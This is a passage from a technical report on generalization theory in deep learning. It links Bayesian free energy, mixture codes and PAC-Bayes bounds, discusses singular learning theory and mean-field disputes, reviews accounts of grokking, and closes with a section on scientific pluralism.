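| C | 1/4 | 9 of 10 | 0.0268 | 5.22 | 7.22 | 0.756 |

The average of the three probabilities, weighted by the prior, is 0.0089, so F is 6.82 bits. A two-part code, which specifies a hypothesis and then the labels, is shortest with C, at 7.22 bits. The mixture code is 0.40 bits shorter because it adds up the contributions of all three hypotheses instead of selecting one.

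### Fit plus divergence

The free energy also balances fit against distance from the prior. Let q be any distribution over hypotheses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) under q. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. If we rearrange Bayes' rule as p(D | θ) p(θ) = p(D) p(θ | D), take minus the logarithm of both sides, add log q(θ) and average over q, we get

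E_q[−log p(D | θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior) = F + KL(q ‖ posterior)

Here E_q is the average over q. The last term is never negative and is zero only when q is the posterior. So F is the smallest value the left side can take, and only the posterior achieves it.

In the example, putting all the weight on C takes 5.22 bits for the labels and 2 for the divergence, or 7.22 in total. Keeping the prior takes 8.11 bits for the labels and none for the divergence. The posterior takes 5.86 bits for the labels and 0.96 for the divergence, or 6.82 in total.

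The divergence is itself a code length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* uses the bits-back argument from coding theory to describe it as the net number of bits needed to send a hypothesis drawn from q. The sender uses the bits of another message to make the random draw, and the receiver can recover those bits afterwards, so the code length excludes them.

### A bound with the same minimum

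PAC-Bayes theory turns these quantities into guarantees about new data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) It assumes that the examples come independently from one source and that someone fixes the prior before seeing them. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, start from a bound by Olivier Catoni. If the loss on each example lies between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the n training examples, every distribution q satisfies

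E_q[test loss] ≤ a + (b − a)/(1 − e^(a−b)) · [1 − exp(a − J(q)/n − (1/n) ln(1/δ))]

where J(q) = n·E_q[training loss] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The right side depends on q only through J(q), and a smaller J gives a better bound. If the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its label (the log-loss), n times the training loss is −log p(D | θ), so J(q) is the left side of the identity above. The Bayesian posterior therefore gives the best bound, and its J is the free energy. Germain and colleagues credit Peter Grünwald and Tong Zhang with noticing the equality earlier.

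For the three hypotheses, the loss on a label ranges from 0.32 to 2.32 bits. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the posterior's expected loss is 1.45 bits per label, which is useless because guessing gives a loss of only 1 bit. If there were 100 labels and B and C were right equally often, the bound would fall to 0.77 bits, compared with C's training loss of 0.52. With unlimited data, the bound would approach 0.67, still above that training loss.

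This remaining gap is typical of the bounds that reproduce Bayes' rule. Germain and colleagues also give a simpler bound with an adjustable constant. Setting the constant to n makes the Bayesian posterior optimal but leaves a term of ½(b − a)² that does not shrink with more data. Setting it to √n makes that term shrink to zero as n grows, but the optimal distribution then gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does.

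### How the learning coefficient enters

With only three hypotheses, the complexity penalty stops growing as evidence for C accumulates, and F approaches the number of bits needed to encode the labels under C plus the 2 bits needed to identify C. A neural network has a continuum of parameter settings, and each single setting has zero prior probability. But if a setting's average loss is within about 1/n of the best, its total loss over n examples is at most about one unit higher, so the data provide little evidence for preferring the best setting. The free energy is therefore roughly the total loss of the best setting minus the logarithm of the combined prior probability of all settings within about 1/n of the best average loss.

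The volume law from the four-parameter network gives that probability. Substituting ε = 1/n, and writing m for the multiplicity, we get Watanabe's expansion:

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

L is the average training log-loss at the best parameters. In a regular model, the best parameters are unique and the expected loss curves upwards in every direction around them. If the model has d parameters, the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion that statisticians use to compare models. Watanabe's proof makes the argument rigorous for singular models, under conditions that *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) summarizes as analyticity and mild regularity.

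Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, put this expansion inside a PAC-Bayes bound. They bound the posterior's average excess loss on new data by a multiple of

[λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant]/n

For rectified linear networks, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function, so this upper bound can replace λ. If a network with 1,000 parameters can compute that function, λ is at most 500, even when the network in use has a million parameters.

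The theorem applies only to a posterior that gives each example less weight than Bayes' rule does. For regression with noise of variance 1 and predictions between −1 and 1, the weight must be less than a ninth of the Bayesian weight. The constant in the bound can also be very large. Wang and Yang apply the theorem to recovering a matrix from noisy observations of its entries. For a 1,000-by-100 matrix of rank 2, modelled as a product of two matrices with an inner dimension of 10, the learning coefficient λ is 1,490, well below 5,500, which is half the parameter count. With a million observations, λ log n is about 21,000, but the proof allows a constant on the order of 100,000 or more. The learning coefficient determines how the bound behaves as n goes to infinity, but may contribute only a small part of the bound's value at realistic sample sizes.

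### Experiments with compressed language models

Urdshals and colleagues' code, which gave the volume-based lengths for the four-parameter network, extends the three-hypothesis code to continuous models. Sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of distributions, fine enough that every distribution in the model is within a divergence ε of a grid point. The code length for a grid point is −log of the share of parameter volume within about ε of that point. A finer grid improves the fit but lengthens the codes for its points. The best ε is about 1/n, which makes the excess length match the penalty in Watanabe's expansion.

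Engineers usually compress one trained network, so the paper also uses a local learning coefficient, which applies the volume law only to settings near that network. Suppose we round each of the network's d parameters to one of several evenly spaced values. Comparing the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of the region where the loss rises by less than ε informally suggests that each parameter needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits.

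Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a public family of language models all trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at various points in training. To estimate the local coefficient, they moved the weights randomly near their trained values and measured how much the loss rose. They then damaged the models in several ways and, for most methods, recorded how much damage it took to raise the loss by 0.5.

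| Method | Relation to the estimated local coefficient |
|---|---|
| Rounding weights to fewer values | The number of values needed rises linearly over selected ranges of training (R² of at least 0.98) |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | The fraction of parameters needed mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | The tolerable noise mostly falls |
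| Adding equal noise to all weights | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads (units that combine information from different words) at random, then retraining | Curves too irregular to compare |

The results suggest that the estimated coefficient tracks resistance to compression, at least for rounding, but they are weaker evidence for the formula. With a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the leading term is λ/d bits per parameter. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per parameter even for the smallest model. The largest possible value of λ, d/2, would give half a bit, but choosing between two values takes one bit. The experiments therefore test the predicted trend but not the predicted number of bits. Because the coefficient and the number of values needed both rise during training, another quantity that rises steadily might fit about as well.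 Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true coefficients.

### What the equality depends on

The Bayesian free energy, the length of the mixture code and the minimum of the PAC-Bayes objective are equal when the prior, loss and data are the same. By the report's working test, accounts that use this quantity cannot conflict over it. Their agreement also isn't independent evidence. For example, if a Bayesian explains the contrast between true and random labels by free energy and a compression theorist explains it by the length of the mixture code, they have given the same explanation.

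Changing any of the ingredients can break the equality. If we measure loss by the share of wrong answers, the distribution that minimizes the bound is generally not the Bayesian posterior. Even with log-loss, the simplest bounds often don't apply because log-likelihoods are rarely bounded, as *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) points out. A code has a definite length for any data, but the bounds and the expansion above assume independent examples. The prior affects the expansion only through the bounded term, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) cautions that such terms can matter a lot when n is small.

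### Total loss and the next prediction

The free energy can also be a poor guide to test performance. By the chain rule of probability,

−log p(D) = −log p(D₁) − log p(D₂ | D₁) − … − log p(Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁)

So F adds up the losses from predicting each example from the earlier ones, while test performance depends on how well the model predicts the next example. LaMont and Wiggins draw this distinction between the free energy and its rate of growth with n. In Watanabe's expansion, the total penalty is λ log n to leading order, so each new example adds about λ/n. A model that predicted badly at first can have a high F even if it now predicts well.

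Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, constructed a case in which the marginal likelihood was higher for the model that predicted worse. They generated data from waves of nine frequencies and compared a model that had all nine with one that had only three. The correct model predicted better from about the fiftieth data point, but at 100 points its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the three-frequency model, and it stayed lower until there were 297 points. When Lotfi and colleagues counted only the predictions made after the first 85 points, the correct model scored 28.9 and the three-frequency model 11.5. The mismatch arose because the prior allowed larger high-frequency waves than the data contained. With a better prior, the nine-frequency model did well on both measures.

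They also ranked 25 image-classification networks. When the prior kept weights close to zero, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. With broader priors, the correlation turned negative, although the prior had little effect on accuracy. These calculations use an approximation that penalizes large parameter counts, so the wave example, which needs no approximation, is more reliable evidence.

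None of this contradicts the bound from Germain and colleagues. A higher marginal likelihood gives a stronger guarantee, but the model with the weaker guarantee may still have the lower test error. The guarantee requires choosing the model before seeing the data. Comparing k models adds log k to the divergence, and tuning a prior continuously to raise the marginal likelihood removes the guarantee.

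### Tight bounds and explanations

Even a numerically tight bound may not explain why a network generalizes. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first meaningful guarantees for networks of practical size by compressing them, but described the bounds as "far from tight". *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) improved on such results and concluded that compression alone is enough to explain many of the ways networks generalize.

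Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, dispute that conclusion. The newer bounds add the training error of the compressed network to a penalty based on its divergence from the prior. As Zhang and Louis added training examples, the compressed network's training error rose until it tracked its test error, while the divergence hardly changed. They infer that the bound is tight mainly because compression damages the network enough to give it a large training error. The original network may have almost no training error, so the bound is more informative about the compression method than about why the original network works.

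Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the marginal likelihood of an infinitely wide network. The bound ranked three image datasets correctly by difficulty and rose smoothly as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones. But it has the same value for every optimizer and cannot reflect feature learning.

### The missing optimizer

The free energy does not depend on how training proceeds, as with the four-parameter network. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to any distribution that training produces, but does not determine which distribution that will be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the geometry of singular learning theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

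One kind of code does include the optimizer. The prequential code in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* follows the chain rule, but replaces each Bayesian prediction with the prediction of a network trained on the earlier blocks of data. The receiver can repeat the training after decoding each block, so the sender doesn't need to transmit the weights. The regret is the total length of this message minus the length of the labels under the final network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between regret and generalization error was above 0.9.

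Part of that correlation follows from the definition of regret. If the final network fits the labels almost perfectly, the regret is nearly the sum of the losses on labels the network had not yet seen, which is close to a test error measured during training. The paper also proves that, for networks that nearly fit the data, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, under the distribution that the training method produces. This connects compression to the optimizer, but the prequential code and the Bayesian mixture code can differ in length, so Watanabe's expansion does not automatically apply to the prequential code.

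## The view that some accounts are rivals

Two accounts would most clearly be rivals if they implied different values for the free energy of the same network, given the same data and prior.

Jesse Hoogland, who works on singular learning theory, made an early and blunt case for rivalry in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (2023). Hoogland argued that classical theories of learning start from mistaken assumptions, measure the wrong things and take "the wrong limits". Hoogland also dismissed the kernel account, called compression and PAC-Bayes methods oversold, and considered singular learning theory the most likely route to a theory of deep learning because it has stronger foundations and connects the structure of individual models to the properties of the whole class.

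The post opened a planned series, and Hoogland agreed with a commenter that it didn't contain enough evidence. The commenter also argued that a theory of deep learning should predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and that the kernel account had done this better than singular learning theory. Part of the post's criticism also applies to singular learning theory, Hoogland's own choice, because its central quantity, the free energy, is also the minimum of a PAC-Bayes objective.

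The summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, attributes generalization to degeneracy, which means that parameters can change in some directions without changing the loss. This is a claim about what causes generalization, so it can conflict with other accounts.

### Two values for one free energy

Dmitry Vaintrob's LessWrong post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* compares singular learning theory (SLT) with a mean-field calculation of the same quantity for a network that learns modular addition. The two accounts disagree, and because both describe a Bayesian posterior, the difference between posteriors and gradient descent doesn't explain why.

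Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with P = 401 positions, numbered from 0, 400 + 3 = 2. The network receives two numbers and has to output their modular sum.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel published the mean-field calculation in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023). The network has one hidden layer of neurons that square their input, and the calculation assumes that noisy training with weight decay continues until the weights follow the posterior. Under the mean-field scaling, neurons affect one another only through the average kernel and the remaining error, so it is enough to find the distribution of a single neuron's weights. Many neurons drawn from that distribution must together produce the error assumed at the start.

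The symmetry of the clock allows Rubin and colleagues to split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies. Let Φ be the squared strength of one wave, assumed equal for the two inputs. Minus the logarithm of its probability is then proportional to

S(Φ) = Φ − ca²Φ² + γΦ³/3

Here, a is the share of the target that the network has not yet learned, and c grows as the training noise falls. The first term penalizes large weights, and the second favours waves that reduce the error. The third comes from a penalty of strength γ, which Rubin and colleagues choose so that the frequencies stay separate.

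When ca² is small, S is lowest at Φ = 0, and the neurons contain only random fluctuations. When ca² reaches √(4γ/3), a second minimum becomes as low as the first, and some neurons move to it. Their waves reduce a, which lowers ca² and keeps the rest from moving. The network then contains both kinds of neuron, much as a cooling vapour contains droplets. In a numerical solution with P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, this mixed phase lasts while the noise variance falls from about 0.227 to about 0.175, and the unlearned share of the target falls from 1 to 0.7.

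Vaintrob argues that because the neurons are nearly independent, the leading part of the free energy is a fixed amount per neuron, which comes from a numerical integral over the neuron distribution. SLT instead ties the complexity part of the free energy to the geometry around the best parameter settings, through a learning coefficient that is always rational, such as 5/6 for the cubic version of the four-parameter network. According to Vaintrob, no region around a singularity controls the free energy in the nearly independent case, and the value of the integral isn't rational.

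No experiment can distinguish a rational number from a nearby irrational one, so a better test is whether the estimated learning coefficient levels off as the number of examples grows, as it should if a singularity governs the posterior. Vaintrob believes it doesn't level off the way SLT predicts in the regimes that matter, but the post gives no measurements.

He also writes that experiments confirm the mean-field prediction. He and Greenspan make a stronger claim in *mean field sequence an introduction*, describing the explanation of modular addition as verified "to extremely high precision". However, the main experiment Rubin and colleagues report used a different task. They trained ensembles of 200 networks, each starting with 700 neurons, on a target that combined a linear and a cubic function of one direction in a 150-dimensional input. The measured weight distribution approached the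 predicted one as they scaled up the system.

For modular addition, they solved their equations numerically, and the result was consistent with earlier experiments in Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), where the weights form cosine waves. These comparisons support the mean-field description of individual neurons but don't measure the free energy that Vaintrob and the defenders of SLT disagree about.

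The cubic experiment gives clearer evidence against a fixed kernel. The Gaussian-process kernel for this network treats all cubic functions of the input alike. There are about 500,000 of them, so the kernel needs about that many examples to learn the cubic part of the target. The trained networks began to learn it with 3,000 examples. Rubin and colleagues explain that the neurons first find the relevant direction from the linear part, which is easy to learn, and then use it to learn the cubic part. They add that proving the improvement needs further work.

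Mean-field calculations can be wrong about generalization too. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) derived a mean-field theory for two-layer networks trained with noise. It predicted roughly when feature learning would begin, but substantially underestimated how much generalization would then improve. It left out a feedback effect in which neurons that respond to a useful input come to respond to it more strongly. When they included this effect, the theory matched the measured learning curves. Evidence against a singularity-based formula therefore doesn't necessarily support the simplest mean-field one.

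### A matrix without a gap

Vaintrob's more general objection is that exact singularities are fragile. A model with one parameter w and an average loss of w⁴ has a learning coefficient of 1/4. If we add 0.0001w² to the loss, the coefficient becomes 1/2, as in an ordinary model. But the added term matters only when w² is below about 0.0001, where the loss is below about 10⁻⁸, so it takes roughly 100 million examples to notice the difference. With fewer examples, the model behaves as if its coefficient were still 1/4.

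The coefficient in the infinite-data limit is therefore misleading at any ordinary sample size, as Vaintrob warns. The nearby singularity gives the right answer because the two terms differ so much in size that we can ignore the small one over a wide range of n. Vaintrob's second case is a problem without such a separation in size.

A two-layer linear network has to learn to write a matrix as the product of two others. The matrix acts along a set of independent directions, and its singular values measure how strongly it acts along each one. SLT makes a special prediction when some singular values are exactly zero, as in Wang and Yang's example of a rank-2 matrix. The prediction applies only when n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value.

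Vaintrob notes that most singular values in the weight matrices of real networks roughly follow a power law, s_i = i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. SLT can't be applied to such values by treating all those below some cutoff as zero. For example, if α = 0.5 and the first 100 of 1,000 singular values are kept, the smallest kept value is 0.1, so the sample size n has to be much larger than 100 for the formula to hold. But the next value is 0.0995, and ignoring it requires n to be much smaller than about 101. No sample size meets both conditions, and the same problem arises at any other cutoff. The discarded values are also not negligible together, since they account for 31% of the sum of the squares.

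As n grows, more of the singular values become distinguishable from zero, so the effective complexity keeps rising instead of settling at a fixed coefficient. Vaintrob reports that the SLT formula gets even the power law of the free energy wrong in this case, although his post omits most of the derivation. He adds that this objection might fail if the directions that matter don't follow the power law, or if factoring a matrix is a poor model of learning in general.

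Researchers could test both possibilities by estimating the free energy of a trained layer at many values of n and comparing the estimates with the exact formula for its measured singular values. A defender of SLT, commenting on *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, points to separate work by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet on effective loss functions and how the estimated coefficient depends on them.

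### Whether the leading terms lead

Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had responded to similar worries before Vaintrob's post. In a 2024 interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he said that theory alone can't establish whether the predicted jumps between solutions occur in real systems, because nobody knows all the lower-order terms in the expansion. He regards the theory's validity as an empirical question.

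Murfet's group found the predicted jumps in a toy model of superposition, a small network that has to store more features than its hidden layer has dimensions. Murfet has said in online discussion that the free-energy formula worked surprisingly well there at fairly small n, but he told Filan that the constant term was "not insignificant" in those experiments. The group also found four or five stages in the training of language models with about three million parameters. These stages occurred during gradient descent, whereas the theory describes changes in a posterior as data accumulate. Murfet acknowledges that the step from one to the other has no rigorous justification.

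He doesn't think the kernel account and SLT are ultimately rivals. In his words, "if things are both true, then they meet somewhere". That still leaves open which formula to use for a particular network.

In 2026 two commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* argued about SLT's use of the limit where n goes to infinity. The critic said that this limit is the opposite of overparameterization, and guessed that networks usually generalize before the terms that SLT treats as leading become the largest. The defender replied that physicists use such expansions successfully all the time and that only experiments can show where they hold. The critic answered that estimating the neglected terms or solving some cases exactly can also show this.

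Suppose that two regions of parameter space fit the data equally well, and the one that generalizes has a learning coefficient lower by 5 but a constant term higher by 50. The posterior favours that region once 5 log n exceeds 50, at about 22,000 examples. If its constant term is higher by 100, this takes about 485 million examples. In a network with a million weights, an average difference of only 0.0001 per weight in the prior's contribution would produce the difference of 100. But the difference in learning coefficients may also grow with the size of the network, so the calculation doesn't show which side is right.

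The critic also raised a case in which the leading term may not help. Suppose a learner accepts every parameter setting whose outputs are within a fixed distance of the training labels. The acceptable settings then fill a region whose volume stays above zero as the tolerance for further error goes to zero. The volume law would give every such region a learning coefficient of zero, so the comparison would depend entirely on the constant term, which here is the region's volume under the prior.

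Estimating the free energies of a memorizing region and a generalizing region at several values of n would settle the dispute for a given network. SLT explains the posterior's switch between the regions if, around that switch, the difference in free energy changes in proportion to log n with the slope that the learning coefficients predict, but not if the constant term accounts for most of the difference.

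### Grokking as a test

Modular addition is also the standard example of grokking. Networks often fit the training pairs quickly, keep failing on the other pairs for a long time, and then start to get them right quite suddenly. Power and colleagues reported and named the effect in 2022. Three of the many explanations proposed since then are relevant to the rivalry between accounts.

On the lazy-to-rich explanation, the network starts near the kernel regime, where it can fit the training pairs but can't generalize, and leaves only later. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove part of this in *Why Do You Grok?*. They show that in the kernel regime, a learner for which relabelling the numbers simply relabels the predictions can't predict accurately without seeing at least a fixed fraction of all possible pairs. The paper also proves that networks of squaring neurons generalize from substantially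 fewer pairs if they fit the data exactly with bounded weights.

In 2023 Varma and co-workers proposed the circuit-efficiency explanation. The network can memorize the training pairs or learn a general method. Memorizing is faster, but the general method is more efficient: it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore gradually shifts the network towards the general method.

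Rubin and colleagues offer the phase-transition explanation, in which the most probable state of the network changes abruptly as the data increase or the noise falls. Their explanation does not involve training time, because they study networks that have already reached equilibrium.

| Pair | Where they conflict | Measurement that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy-to-rich and circuit efficiency | What causes the delay | Start outside the kernel regime with the same weight decay, and see whether the delay disappears |
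| Lazy-to-rich and phase transition | Only if someone uses the equilibrium transition to explain the delay | Change the starting weights but not the prior, data or noise, and see whether the delay changes |
| Circuit efficiency and phase transition | Only if the solution with smaller weights fills less of the parameter space | Find such a case and see which solution prevails after long training |

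The circuit efficiency and phase transition accounts are the most similar. Under the formula for S(Φ), a neuron learns a wave when the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for larger weights, which is similar to the trade-off in circuit efficiency. The lazy-to-rich account also overlaps with circuit efficiency, because its proof of generalization relies on a bound on the weights.

Gromov provides evidence on the first pair. His two-layer networks grok modular arithmetic under plain gradient descent on squared error, without regularization, so weight decay can't cause their switch from memorizing to generalizing. Supporters of circuit efficiency could reply that gradient descent has an implicit bias towards small weights, but they would need to show this for his networks.

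Weight decay does seem to matter in other set-ups. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes grokking as a three-stage process in which weight decay removes unneeded frequencies. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) cites experiments in which a sharp boundary, at a weight decay of about 1.0, separated settings that led to grokking from settings that didn't. The same delay may have different causes in different networks.

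The phase-transition explanation also leaves part of the process unexplained. Rubin and colleagues derive the waves from the symmetry of the task and the form of the posterior. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that even if waves can solve modular addition, gradient descent need not find them, and that nobody has fully explained why it does. The paper tries to explain this using the largest terms of the gradient, which it derives from the training data.

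### Whether grokking is a phase transition

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the existing physical accounts of grokking incompatible and say they lack a common test. They borrow a test from physics and examine how the change sharpens as the system grows. A steep learning curve doesn't establish a phase transition, because many smooth processes look steep at a single system size. They measure size by P, the number of positions on the clock, and keep the network the same.

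They trained small transformers on different fractions of the possible pairs, using 50 random seeds for each combination of P and fraction. For each trained network, they measured the ratio of the variation in its hidden representations along the five strongest directions to the variation along the rest. This ratio is high when the representation has become organized.

The change from low to high ratios became sharper as P increased. For a statistic computed from the spread between seeds, the curves for different values of P crossed near the same training fraction, about 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.42 in a closer study with P up to 397. Bi and colleagues also compared two formulas for how the largest fluctuations between seeds depend on P. In the first, the fluctuations grow without limit, as at a phase transition, and in the second they level off. The data strongly favoured the first.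 This is evidence against a smooth change, at least of the simple kind in the second formula, but it concerns the final state at each training fraction, not the delay during training.

The experiments didn't settle whether this transition is first-order or continuous. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, two distinct states coexist at the threshold, while in a continuous one the system moves gradually away from its old state. One statistic suggested a first-order transition at the two largest values of P. But the networks at a given setting formed a single cluster, and Bi and colleagues would have expected two if distinct states coexisted.

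That single cluster is weak evidence against Rubin and colleagues' theory. In their theory, the two states coexist among the neurons of each network, so networks trained from different seeds could all contain similar mixtures and resemble one another. A more direct test would measure the wave strengths of individual neurons near the threshold. Two separate groups, one near zero and one far from it, would support the first-order theory, while a single group moving steadily away from zero would support a continuous transition.

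## The view that incompatible models should be kept side by side

Disputes like the one over grokking can last for years before anyone runs the experiments that would settle them. In the meantime, it makes sense for different groups to pursue different explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) distinguishes this temporary pluralism from stronger views, according to which scientists will always need several models of some phenomena. On some of these views, the models may contradict one another.

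Philosophers developed these views for physics, biology and the social sciences. Little published philosophy directly addresses the five accounts of deep learning, so the applications to neural networks below are this report's own, and none of the philosophers named here has endorsed them.

### Integrating partial models

Mitchell, who objected to Sherman's rule about levels, calls her position integrative pluralism. She starts from the fact that every model leaves something out. *The landscape of integrative pluralism* (Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a protein folding into its working shape. Physicists compare the energies of the possible shapes and treat the surrounding water as uniform. Chemists describe how parts of the protein attract or repel water, but ignore the other molecules in the cell. Biologists include those molecules, some of which help proteins fold. Nobody can translate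 one of these models into another, because each contains something the others omit.

Mitchell wants scientists to combine such models when they explain a particular case, such as the division of labour in honeybee colonies. She thinks each case has a single correct combined explanation, so proposed explanations of it can compete. But she doesn't expect the combinations to add up to a general theory, only to "islands of local unification".

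Deep learning already has two such islands. One set of equations covers the kernel and mean-field accounts, and the free energy connects singular learning theory with compression. Deulofeu and Suárez (2023) object that Mitchell's project relies on scientists having similar goals and wanting integration, which they consider insufficient. In both islands, the theories also share a quantity with the same definition, which suggests that integration requires this too. Implicit bias researchers and singular learning theorists both want to know which solutions learning favours, but implicit bias researchers usually calculate a norm and singular learning theorists a learning coefficient, and no general formula connects these quantities.

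Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters, who edited a 2006 book on pluralism, defend a stronger version of it. *Scientific Pluralism*, a review of the book in Metapsychology, quotes its general idea that some phenomena "cannot be fully explained by a single theory". Longino defines the opposing view, monism, as the claim that every natural process has exactly one correct account and that all correct accounts can fit into a single consistent whole. Kellert, Longino and Waters think scientists should not assume monism in advance.

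Longino's main example is research on human behaviour. Behaviour geneticists divide the variation in a trait such as aggression into genetic and environmental parts. Researchers who study families compare different environments in much more detail, but usually don't measure genes. Each group divides up the possible causes differently, so their results don't simply add together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Longino and Waters attribute lasting inconsistency between models to features of the world, such as its complexity. If they are right, scientists shouldn't expect to remove the inconsistency by choosing one model or integrating several.

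The case for permanently keeping inconsistent models is much weaker for neural networks than for human behaviour. The accounts of deep learning do make incompatible assumptions. For example, the kernel account and singular learning theory take opposite limits of width and data. But theorists chose these limits largely because they make the mathematics solvable, and they can also study width and data growing together. The argument from complexity is also weaker, because an engineer can repeat a training run and change only the optimizer, whereas nobody can raise the same child twice with different genes.

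### Models as perspectives

Ronald Giere, whose perspectivism is described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, compares models to ways of seeing. What people see depends on the world and on their eyes, which respond only to certain wavelengths. Scientific instruments are selective too. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity. Giere argues that models are also selective, and that scientists should judge them by how closely they resemble their targets in the respects that matter for a given purpose. In his view, a scientific claim is true only relative to a perspective.

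Massimi (2018) defends a different version in *Perspectival modeling*, arguing that some models explore what might exist. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, use many models of particles that nobody has found, and their experiments gradually rule out some of the possibilities. These models can disagree without implying that anything real has contradictory properties. Massimi is replying to critics of perspectivism, who usually assume that a model represents its target by matching some of its actual properties. On that assumption, if two successful models matched properties that exclude each other, the target would have to be contradictory.

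Massimi's version fits some uses of learning theory well. The four-parameter network proves that training can favour sparse solutions without any penalty on the weights. Singular learning theory shows that a Bayesian learner with a very large model need not generalize poorly. Both are results about what is possible, so they can't conflict. But the random-label experiment raises the question of how a network that was actually trained generalized, and a list of possible ways doesn't answer it.

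### Two models of the atomic nucleus

The philosopher Margaret Morrison tested perspectivism on nuclear physics, where scientists use more than two dozen models of the nucleus. The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of incompressible fluid, which Berkeley Lab's *Theoretical Models* describes using quantities such as volume energy and surface energy. Particles in a liquid constantly collide with their neighbours, but in the shell model, protons and neutrons move almost independently, in orbits that form shells like those of electrons in an atom.

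Each model explains some facts that the other explains poorly. The liquid drop model explains how a nucleus can stretch and split in two. It also predicts the binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. For lead-208, one common set of constants gives a binding energy about 12 million electronvolts below the measured value of 1,636 million. The error is less than 1%, but it is larger than the energy needed to remove one neutron. The shell model explains why this prediction is too low. Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, and both numbers complete a shell, which binds the nucleus unusually tightly.

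A perspectivist could say that the nucleus is a drop from one perspective and a set of shells from another. Morrison objects that physicists know the nucleus is a quantum object, so the liquid drop model, which is classical, can't be literally right. The shell model is quantum, but its predictions sometimes fail, and she argues that current theory doesn't explain why. Physicists can therefore judge each model only by its predictions. In a 2011 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she calls perspectivism in this case "simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism", the view that models are only tools for prediction.

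Morrison thinks the remedy is better physics. *Reconstructing Reality*, Reutlinger and Hartmann's review of her 2015 book, quotes her remark that "no amount of philosophical wizardry can solve what is essentially a scientific problem". Physicists have made some progress on this problem. In 1967 Vilen Strutinsky combined the two models by taking the smooth part of the energy from the liquid drop model and adding a correction for the shells. This is the kind of integration Mitchell describes, but the method doesn't by itself explain how one nucleus can resemble both a drop and a set of shells.

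*Models of the Nucleus* argues that the two models are incompatible as descriptions of things, such as the nucleus and its parts, but compatible as descriptions of processes. Another possible reply, noted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Giere would probably reject Morrison's assumption that the nucleus has definite properties apart from any model. That reply is weak for neural networks, because an experimenter can record every weight.

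Morrison's objection applies to some pairs of learning theories but not others. Calling the kernel and mean-field accounts perspectives is harmless but adds nothing to the equations they share. But for modular addition, singular learning theory and the mean-field calculation seem to give different free energies for the same posterior. If they do, at least one of them is wrong or outside its range, and calling them two perspectives would hide the mistake. For large language models, no theory yet predicts which account will give the best approximation, and treating all five as equally valid perspectives would misrepresent this gap in knowledge as a finding about networks.

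### The same system in different circumstances

Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, thinks that many apparent contradictions disappear once we specify the circumstances. For example, salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with salt. Salt has a disposition to dissolve that shows itself only in some conditions, so we need not conclude that it is both soluble and insoluble, or that its solubility is a matter of perspective.

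Chakravartty treats models of water in the same way. Engineers model water as a continuous medium when they study how it flows, and chemists model it as separate particles when they study how a substance spreads through it. Water behaves like a continuous medium in some circumstances and like a collection of particles in others, and both facts are true from every perspective. He extends the idea of contrastive why-questions to questions about what something is. On his view, asking what water is means asking which of its dispositions matter in one set of circumstances rather than another.

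This works well for the 200-unit network that Chizat and co-workers studied at different output multipliers. "The features move" and "the features stay fixed" are each true of the network at a different multiplier, so they don't contradict each other.

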